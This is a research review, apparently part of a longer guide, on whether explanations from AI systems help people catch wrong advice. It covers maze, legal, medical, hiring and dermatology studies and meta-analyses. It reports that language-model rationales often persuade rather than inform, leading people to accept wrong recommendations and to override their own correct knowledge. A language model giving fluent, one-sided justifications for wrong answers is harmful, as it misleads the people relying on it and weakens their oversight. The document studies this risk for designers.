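Even when a check is possible, people may skip it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple version of this idea is that checking is worthwhile when

(q − p) × B > c,

where p is the chance of being right by accepting the advice, q the chance after checking, B the value of a right answer and c the cost of the effort. A good explanation lowers c, and higher stakes raise B. A more accurate model raises p, which leaves less reason to check.

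Five studies, which shared some participants' data, tested the proposal on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated model named the right exit for 80% of the mazes in most of the studies, and people in a pilot got 83.5% right without help. Some participants also saw the model's route highlighted on the maze. The route crossed a wall whenever the model was wrong and never when it was right, so the justification had a visible flaw only when the advice was wrong, and always then, which few real explanations come close to achieving.

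The table gives the estimated difference in overreliance between pairs of conditions. A positive number means people accepted more wrong advice in the condition named first. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, since they are too large to be differences between proportions.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (10 × 10): no explanation vs highlighted route | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
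| Medium maze (25 × 25): no explanation vs highlighted route | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard maze (50 × 50): no explanation vs highlighted route | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium maze: written directions vs highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard maze: written directions vs highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard maze: bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. If the estimates are log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong exit on hard mazes were nearly six times as high without the route. The written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but were harder to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. A larger bonus also made people more careful. By the inequality above, a check that always led to the right exit would be worth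 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one.

In a small exploratory study, the recommended route turned blue beyond any illegal crossing, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. This suggests that people reject advice when they can plainly see that it is wrong. But a program that can mark its own illegal crossings could withhold those recommendations, so the result is of little use to a designer.

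Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried the same idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, highlighting the text that supported the model's answer. They saw no large effect, stopped well short of the planned number of participants and didn't report the values. They suspect that even their harder version, with five paragraphs, was easy to skim for the answer. This explanation fits their account, but they came up with it after seeing the result. Even a highlighted sentence that settles a factual question can add little if people could have found it almost as quickly themselves.

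The maze study did not test high-stakes decisions. A wrong exit cost participants at most 50 cents and harmed nobody. A doctor or judge has much stronger reasons to check, but may also have many cases waiting. None of the study's hypotheses compared the person and model together with both the person alone and the model alone, so the study is better evidence about overreliance than about complementary performance, even though Fok and Weld count it among their five successes.

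### How much faithfulness matters

Someone can check a drawn route by following it, without knowing how the program found it. Fok and Weld therefore put verification ahead of faithfulness for a single decision. They cite Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning. Such a justification is unfaithful, but it is still useful to a colleague who can check it. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be completely faithful but almost useless for checking whether the answer is right.

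The argument is weaker for someone who uses the same model over many cases, because they can learn where it fails. Photographers, for example, learn that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow and override it there. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn this. An unfaithful explanation could lead them to distrust the model where it works well.

Debugging also depends on faithfulness. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* points out that developers who use explanations to debug a model are assumed to know the right answers already. They need to learn what the model computes, and an unfaithful explanation could lead them to look for a fault that isn't there. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to decisions on single cases, so debugging isn't a counterexample to it.

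A more serious worry is that an explanation can deceive a reader who can only partly check the answer. A system can choose an answer for one reason and show only evidence that supports it, and each piece of that evidence may pass inspection. The highlighted praise in the film review would mislead a reader in this way whether or not anyone intended it. If the reader can check the answer completely, as with a legal route through a maze, a false account of how the program found it can't make the answer wrong. Faithfulness therefore matters less the more completely the answer can be checked, but in most real decisions the check is far from complete.

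### Knowledge, chance and separate mistakes

A person has to know something about the task to recognise a right answer. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* argues this formally. If a person already has the case and the model's recommendation, an explanation computed only from the model and the case gives them no more information about the right answer, unless they bring some knowledge of their own. In the paper's example, an alien who knows no human language has to sort articles by topic. If the model highlights "basketball" in an article that it classifies as sport, the alien learns that the model connects the two, but not whether the connection is correct. In an accompanying experiment, participants agreed with the model more often when an anonymised display kept them from using what they knew.

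The proof assumes that the model has no information that could improve its own recommendation, but this isn't always true of language models. For example, the explanation in the previous section included the false claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with the population figures that refuted that claim. The reader still had to know how to compare the figures.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* suggests adding information about the model's errors for people who know little about a task. For example, a tool that detects fake reviews could report that it has been right 90% of the time when the word "Chicago" was important to its prediction. People who see the right answer at a glance don't need an explanation. Explanations can help most when people would recognise a right answer quickly but take a long time to find it themselves.

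Chance also limits how well advice can be checked. Suppose 30% of defendants with identical records reoffend. Predicting that none of them will is right 70% of the time, but no explanation based on the record can show which predictions will be wrong. Even a judge who verifies that a defendant's record is accurate can't tell whether the prediction will come true.

Even with plenty of knowledge and little chance involved, a pair can do better than both its members only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell who is right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the condition for decisions with two options. Assume that the person keeps any answer on which they and the model already agree. Then

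accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the model = R − L,

where R is the share of cases in which the person correctly overrides wrong advice and L the share in which they wrongly override right advice. To beat the model, the person must make more good overrides than bad ones. To beat the person working alone, the pair must likewise have more cases in which the advice corrects the person than cases in which it misleads them.

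Campagner and colleagues applied their analysis to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians judged each case before and after seeing a model's advice. Complementary performance appeared in three. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' bad overrides outnumbered their good ones. In one of these four, which used knee scans, radiologists working alone were right in 76% of their judgments and the model in 80%, and both were wrong in about 5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right about 95% of the time, but the radiologists' accuracy after seeing the advice was 77%.

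Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong model can discourage people from correcting it. Their counts for the knee scans point to a different problem. When the radiologists disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 91% of the time when that answer was right and 84% of the time when it was wrong. They readily overrode the model but could hardly tell when they should. Because the radiologists and the model made different mistakes, they had an opportunity to do better together, but the radiologists lacked a way to check which of them was wrong.

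### A decision with separate requirements

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much better suited to checking. A default judgment is a court's ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and they have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. When the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, they found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it altogether.

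Their assistant uses GPT-4.1, a language model that newer ones have surpassed. For each requirement, it extracts quotations and tables from the filings, and a program discards any that it can't find in the originals. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the evidence. For example, it may state that the complaint dates the last payment to 4 December 2022, and quote the sentence with its page number. The filings average about 55 pages, so confirming the date is much quicker than finding it.

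In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The results cover 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and spent 12.8 seconds less on each one, or about a quarter less time.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
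|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

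Students with the assistant did better than both unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but their lead over the assistant was one to three points, which Worledge and colleagues didn't find statistically significant. Students who accepted every recommendation would have beaten the unaided group on every requirement. No group saw recommendations without quotations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quotations contributed. Students caught most of the assistant's errors, though they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students judged correctly.

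The time savings mostly fit the idea that checking helps when it replaces a search. They were largest for requirements where the reader has to look through many pages for a particular fact. They were smaller and not statistically significant for tracing the ownership of a debt, which takes more reasoning.

These checks can also be one-sided. A quotation can prove that a complaint states an address, but not that the address is missing from 55 pages. For the last requirement in the table, however, two quoted amounts can prove that the plaintiff requested too much. In the 18 reviews of cases with this defect, students found it 61% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant. This is consistent with people catching defects more easily when a quotation can prove them, but Worledge and colleagues caution that the small number of defects limits what such figures can show.

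### Questions to ask before building an explanation

- Is there a right answer that someone could establish from the evidence available now? If it depends on future events, an explanation can help people check the inputs but not the outcome.
- How long does it take to solve a case, and how long to check a recommendation? If the times are similar, expect people to accept the advice unchecked or to ignore it.
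- Does the check work for every answer the model can give? If it can confirm "yes" but not "no", people will need another way to test a "no".
- Do the people who will use the aid know enough to recognise a right answer? If not, information about when the model tends to be wrong may help them more than its reasons.
- When the model is wrong, how often would the person have been right alone? If they usually make the same mistakes, even a reliable warning will lead to few correct decisions.
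- Do people have the time and a reason to check? If the model is nearly always right and the queue is long, they may stop checking even when it is easy.

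## Why explanations often persuade instead of inform

An explanation can change people's decisions even when they don't check whether the explanation is sound. If it leads them to accept more correct advice and also more incorrect advice, the gains and losses partly cancel out, which may be why researchers have found so little effect on average accuracy.

### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines many studies by converting their results to a common unit. Here the unit is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

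Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with a model's help did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better, with an effect size of 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Neither effect differed significantly between experiments that showed an explanation and those that didn't.

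Vaccaro and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they suggest that researchers should therefore pay less attention to explanations. The comparison mixes experiments with different tasks, models and participants. They also suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of model, but they had too few studies to test this.

A more informative comparison is between people who received advice with an explanation and people who received the same advice without one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes 11 such comparisons, with 999 observations. The explanation added 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30). In a larger set of 33 comparisons, people with explained advice beat people with no aid by 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), so most of the benefit probably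 came from the recommendation itself.

Although the average effect is near zero, Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, which covers both substantial harm and substantial benefit. They also count a displayed confidence score as an explanation, which many designers would not.

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers three times as many articles. Across data from 7,706 participants, explained advice improved performance slightly more than unexplained advice. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature weights, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

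A null result can also mean that people ignored the explanations. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that people could tell to some extent when a model was right, and that explanations didn't significantly change this. Researchers have to look at right and wrong advice separately to find out whether explanations do nothing or help and harm about equally.

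### When the model is no better than the person

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight of the early experiments that seemed to show explanations worked, and found that the model alone had outperformed the people it was helping, with or without explanations. In one, which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. When the model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

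Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and people in a pilot were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. In the third task, participants answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model scored 65% on these questions, and people in a pilot scored 67%. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the model.

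Some participants worked alone, and others saw the model's recommendation with its confidence. The remaining groups also saw reasons, in one of these forms:

- reasons for the recommended answer only
- reasons for the model's two most likely answers
- reasons for both answers when the model's confidence was low, and otherwise only for the recommended one

For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted words that LIME selected or, in one condition, a phrase that a researcher chose by hand. For the LSAT questions, the reasons were written arguments of at most two sentences.

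Every group that had the model's help outperformed both the model and the people who worked alone, but no form of explanation significantly improved on showing only the model's recommendation and confidence. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the reasons for the recommended answer.

This difference is small because two larger ones partly cancel out. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the recommended answer were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the model was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. The reasons made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

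The exception was book reviews, where seeing reasons for the recommended answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, saw the model make obvious mistakes, and learned to rely on it less. Participants' comments support this, since 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions. But Bansal and colleagues proposed this account after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

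More convincing explanations didn't help either. When a researcher picked the phrases, 50% to 53% of participants found the explanations useful, compared with 38% to 40% when LIME picked them, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Few people seem to have used the explanations as a check. In the coded comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 said they used it to test the model's reasoning, and another 29 said they used it to skim the text faster.

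For the LSAT questions, a researcher shortened a textbook's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. Participants therefore couldn't tell from the quality of the writing whether an answer was right.

### Why wrong advice can come with a good argument

A language model can create the same situation without anyone intending it. It writes its explanation from the case and from the answer it has settled on, and it has no separate access to the truth. If it mistakes an inflammation around the heart for a heart attack, it can describe the signs of a heart attack just as fluently as it would for a patient who was really having one. Khanna and colleagues write this as

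Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x),

where e is the explanation, x the model's answer and θ the right answer. Once we know what the model answered, the explanation tells us nothing further about whether the answer is right.

Readers take a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right. This is often sensible with people, because speakers who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge. A language model can be wrong without doing either.

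Khanna and colleagues represent the reader's mistake as an extra weight, w = exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ how strongly the reader responds to that. In their experiment, the reader chooses among five drugs. If p is the probability the reader first gives to the recommended drug, and μ the model's accuracy, then afterwards the reader gives it

p × μ × w ÷ [p × μ × w + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4].

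With w = 1, this is the correct way to combine the reader's first opinion with the advice. A larger w has the same effect as overestimating the model's accuracy.

In an invented example, a student puts the probability that a drug is the right choice at 70% for the correct drug and 10% for a second drug. A model that is right 73% of the time then recommends the second drug. If the student weighs this advice correctly, the probabilities become 35% for the correct drug and 55% for the second. If an explanation doubles the weight the student gives the advice, they become 23% and 71%. A student who reasons perfectly will therefore sometimes follow bad advice, and only the correct drug's further drop from 35% to 23% is due to persuasion.

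The equation above does not imply Khanna and colleagues' assumption that explanations for right and wrong advice are equally good on average. A model may give less coherent explanations for hard cases and also make more mistakes on them. For instance, the few contradictions that Kim and colleagues found were all in explanations for wrong answers. If such differences are common, a careful reader could learn something about whether advice is right from the quality of its explanation, though readers who respond mainly to fluency would still miss most of this information.

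### The experiment with medical students

To test their account, Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 cases like the earlier lipid-lowering one, which gave 3,855 decisions. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, predicted how much the advice would change their certainty, then saw the advice and divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the right drug.

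The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the cases in the question bank. The students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions. Half of the students saw explanations. The table shows the average probability the students gave to the right drug after the advice, with separate rows for those whose first choice had been right or wrong.

| Students | Advice right, no explanation | Advice right, explanation | Advice wrong, no explanation | Advice wrong, explanation |
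|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Right before the advice | 96.2% | 96.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong before the advice | 74.6% | 88.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. They helped most when the student had been wrong and the model was right. They did the most harm when the student had been right and the model was wrong, which is when a person in the loop is supposed to catch the error.

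Wrong advice greatly weakened students' support for the right drug even without an explanation. Students who had initially favoured that drug gave it only 35.7% on average after unexplained wrong advice. Adding an explanation lowered that figure by another 14.4 points, but removing all explanations would still leave most of the overreliance.

Explanations also made students more certain of wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by adding the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 when a student has no preference and 1 when the student is sure. After wrong advice, certainty averaged 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one. A doctor who feels certain has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

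Showing the model's uncertainty did not prevent the harm. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, the explanation lowered students' performance by 6.6 points in the group that saw percentages and by 3.1 points in the other group, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that a convincing story makes an uncertain recommendation seem certain.

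This conclusion seems too strong, because the students who saw percentages were more accurate without an explanation, so their accuracy had more room to drop. Without an explanation, they gave the right drug 18.2% of the time after wrong advice, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. With an explanation, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. The percentages still seem to have protected students somewhat from wrong advice, although the explanation removed much of that protection.

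An exploratory analysis divided the students by how accurate and how certain they had been before the advice. Those who were accurate but unsure lost the most when wrong advice came with an explanation, falling from 22.4% to 10.0%. If this result holds up, explanations do the most harm to people who know enough to reject wrong advice but lack confidence in their own judgment. However, the groups were small, and the combined effect of accuracy and certainty was not statistically significant.

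### How reasons crowd out private knowledge

People who have information the model lacks should be harder to persuade. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people recruited online, who played hiring managers.

Each invented candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined whether hiring the candidate was right. Participants studied ten past decisions to learn how the ratings mattered. In the first 20 rounds, they saw only education and experience, the two ratings the model had. In the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model didn't have it.

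In every round, participants recorded their own decision, saw the advice, and then made a final decision. Chen and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that people use an explanation instead of thinking about the case. They cite *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2024) as evidence that justifications written after the fact can hinder human oversight. In that paper, Lane and colleagues studied 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators on 48 proposals.

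The advice came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that generates step-by-step reasoning before its answer. One group saw only a message that the model was thinking. A second group read a brief version of the reasoning, with one line of argument for the recommendation, and a third read an extensive version with three lines of argument.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with model, same information | Agreed with model, extra knowledge | Gain in accuracy from extra knowledge |
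|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Once they could see personality fit, people in all three groups agreed with the model less often and became more accurate. But among those who had read the model's reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less. Extensive reasoning did not clearly increase agreement more than brief reasoning, so the presence of a plausible argument seems to have mattered more than its length.

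These results are clearer evidence that showing the model's reasoning persuaded people than that it harmed their decisions. The last column is the change in accuracy from the first 20 rounds to the next 20. In the first 20 rounds, people had no private knowledge and did well to follow the model, so seeing its reasoning modestly improved their accuracy. The groups that saw the reasoning gained less afterward partly because they started from a higher level. To measure how much the reasoning worsened decisions once people had private knowledge, we would have to compare the groups' accuracy in the later rounds alone.

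The agreement rates don't have this problem. When people had private knowledge, they agreed with the model about four percentage points more often if they had seen its reasoning, even though they knew it lacked the most important rating, personality fit. Reading a good argument about education and experience apparently made the missing rating seem less important. Even if the argument was correct about both ratings, it contained no information about personality fit.

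### Neutral prose is persuasive too

A team worried about persuasion might instruct the model to write neutrally. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. In the study, 320 people used profiles from one of two datasets to predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. They were given GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had been asked to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

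Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. This effect was weaker with the persuasive explanation and tapered off with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because readers distrusted its exaggerated language.

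Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right. Explanations made people more willing to follow wrong predictions, and in some groups this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. As a result, people were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This analysis was exploratory, with 40 people for each combination of dataset and explanation, and needs repeating. The extremely persuasive text also slowed people down, even though the researchers started the clock only once the whole text was on the screen.

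A team can't prevent overreliance just by removing exaggeration from explanations. In this experiment, the plain account of why a student would probably pass was at least as effective at getting people to agree as the exaggerated one. A designer who compares only styles of explanation, without a group that sees the recommendation alone, may miss an effect that all the styles share.

### How far these results apply

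Most participants were novices. Bansal and colleagues, Marusich and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues recruited people online, and Khanna's medical students had not finished training. Experts might resist a bad argument because they trust their own knowledge, or they might find it more convincing because it uses the language of their field. The study by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that experts would resist, since image-based explanations did not protect practising clinicians from a biased model.

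The tasks were also artificial. An examination question has one right answer and contains everything needed to find it, and a hiring formula with three ratings leaves out most of what matters in a real interview. Researchers need this simplicity to know which advice is wrong, but it means participants can't call a patient's family or ask for another test, as physicians often do to settle a doubt.

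Models have improved since these experiments. Marusich and colleagues produced explanations with newer models and found them similar to the ones they had used. They don't expect people to respond very differently, though they haven't tested this. A more accurate model gives bad advice less often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

Some explanations in the experiments did inform people. For example, when Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted routes on hard mazes, overreliance fell.

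Persuasion can also pay off. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the average effect of explanations was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points.

If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 44% of the time. Most models that anyone would deploy are more accurate than that, so a hospital that cared only about average accuracy would be right to show these explanations.

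This gain calls for caution, partly because some mistakes may do more harm than others. At the accuracy in this experiment, the gain disappears if the harm of losing a right decision to bad advice is about three and a half times the benefit of gaining one from good advice. Also, an explanation that only makes people agree more with the model can't make them more accurate than the model, so the hospital could do as well by letting the model decide alone.

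### Signs of persuasion in a team's own data

A team needs some cases with known answers and a group of people who see the recommendation without the explanation. The following patterns then suggest that the explanation is persuading people more than it informs them:

- **Acceptance rises for wrong advice too.** If people accept right and wrong advice more often by similar amounts, the explanation isn't helping them discriminate. A rise in total acceptance is not enough to show this, because it is welcome when the advice is right.
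- **People abandon right answers.** If people record an answer before seeing the advice, the team can count how often they give up a right one for a wrong one, and whether they do so more often when the advice comes with reasons.
- **People are more certain of their mistakes.** Confidence that rises equally on right and wrong decisions is no use for deciding which cases need a second look.
- **Accuracy approaches the model's but never passes it.** The gain may also disappear on the kinds of case where people and the model are about equally good.
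- **Private knowledge changes fewer decisions.** The team can pick cases where staff knew a relevant fact that was missing from the model's input, and check whether they overrode wrong advice less often when they saw its reasons.
- **Ratings improve and decisions don't.** People may find one explanation clearer or more useful than another and still make the same mistakes with it.
- **People describe the explanation as a shortcut.** They may say that it helped them read faster or settled the matter when they were unsure, but be unable to name anything in it that they checked.

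## Choosing what the explanation should show

A team that finds these signs of persuasion can change what the explanation shows before giving up on explaining. Each form of explanation shows some of the premises behind a recommendation and omits others. A form that reveals a mistyped fact may not reveal a missing consideration, so the team has to know which errors its model makes. It should also compare each form with a simpler display, the recommendation with a confidence score, because Bansal and colleagues found no explanation that significantly improved on that.

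### Feature weights and heat maps

A program produces feature weights by measuring how much the model's output depends on each part of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several methods besides LIME. Some delete or mask one item at a time and record how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each item. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the difference an item makes across the possible combinations of the other items.

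These methods can disagree about the same model and the same case. Suppose a model gives the review "not good" a 10% chance of being positive, "good" alone 90%, "not" alone 40% and an empty text 50%. Deleting "good" raises the score from 10% to 40%, so by this measure the word lowered the score by 30 points. The Shapley value averages two changes. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the score by 40 points, and adding it to "not" lowers it by 30, so on average the word raised the score by 5 points. Both calculations are correct, but the model responded to the two words together, which a list with one weight per word can't show.

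A heat map shows which regions of an image mattered to the model's prediction. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses coarse grids from the later layers of an image classifier. Each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score for the predicted diagnosis depends on it, adds the weighted grids together and colours the places where the total is positive. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that Grad-CAM may colour broad regions instead of precise structures. Other kinds of heat map are often noisy and can change substantially after a small change to the image.

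A heat map can show a doctor whether the model relied on the mole or on a ruler next to it. But the same patch of skin could matter for diagnosing both melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and nevus, an ordinary mole, so the maps for a right and a wrong diagnosis may look alike.

Specialists may get more from explanations written in the terms of their field. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that explains its diagnoses of melanomas and harmless moles in this way. Dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more than a conventional one, but the explanations could have persuaded them without improving their diagnoses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* is a better test because it measured 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on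 harmless moles. This was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Although the average rose, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Highlighted text

Text highlights usually come from the same calculations as feature weights, but show the results as colours instead of numbers. They let a reader quickly see that a model relied on a word it should have ignored, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup example. They don't show how the model combined the words. Sun describes a version that scores each pair of words, so the display can link a name in a claim to the same name in the evidence. A reader can then check whether both passages are about the same person.

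Designers also use highlights to mark a sentence that supports the answer. These look identical to highlights that mark the words that influenced the model. When a highlight marks influence, the reader should ask whether the model ought to have used those words. With a supporting sentence, the reader should check whether it is true and whether it settles the question. If a display doesn't make clear which kind of highlight it uses, people can mistake influence for proof, as may have happened with the highlighted beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study.

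### Similar cases

To find similar cases, a program usually converts each case into a list of numbers and looks for the past cases whose lists are closest. A reader can compare these cases with the current one without knowing anything about the model, but can't see why the program counted them as similar. For example, two photographs of moles may have close lists only because the lighting was the same.

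The designer's choice of cases determines what a reader can learn from them. In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, readers could see the model's past mistakes on similar cases because the display included the true answers. A designer can instead show only cases that have the recommended label. Suppose the ten closest images to a new mole are seven harmless moles and three melanomas, but the model predicts melanoma. The restricted display shows only the three melanomas, so the reader never learns about the seven harmless moles. The labels of examples chosen this way always match the advice, although a reader may still notice that the examples don't look much like the new case.

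### Written rationales

A designer typically produces a written rationale by giving a language model the case and the recommendation and asking for reasons. The rationale states its premises in sentences, so a reader can check each one. But the language model can leave out anything that doesn't fit the recommendation, and it may not be the model that made the recommendation.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, compared this form with heat maps, similar images and a plain prediction in two experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. An image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images, wrote the reasons. The plain prediction came with a confidence score, and the similar images all had the label the classifier predicted. Digital Health Insights'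 *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the published article's main results, which match those in the December 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The preprint also gives the figures for the other forms.

Laypeople each judged 12 moles as melanoma or harmless. The classifier was right about 10 of them. The table shows how the advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

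| What lay people saw | Advice right | Advice wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The forms that helped more when the advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with the plain prediction, the text added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. If those differences held, the text would lower average accuracy for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time. The text's extra harm was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the forms were not.

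The features described in the text were usually there. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Harmless abnormal moles can be asymmetrical too, so asymmetry did little to distinguish the two diagnoses. A dermatologist might have known this, but a lay person couldn't tell from the text.

The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image from a set covering many skin conditions. Without advice, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The plain prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the language-model text by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but this difference was not statistically significant.

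Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Low starting accuracy weakens this evidence. The physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had few right answers to lose, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another didn't change their score. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, because a larger share of the students were right only when the model was right. However, this measure also depends on how many cases people can solve on their own.

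The text did have one advantage for physicians. Their confidence correlated better with their accuracy (0.49 with the text, 0.08 with no advice). If this holds up, a written rationale could help physicians judge when to ask for a second opinion, even if it doesn't improve their diagnoses.

Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. Some participants decided alone and then saw it, while others saw it from the start and later reconsidered their decision with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. However, when the advice came first, a larger share of people were right only on cases where the model was right. Among lay people, that share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with language-model text.

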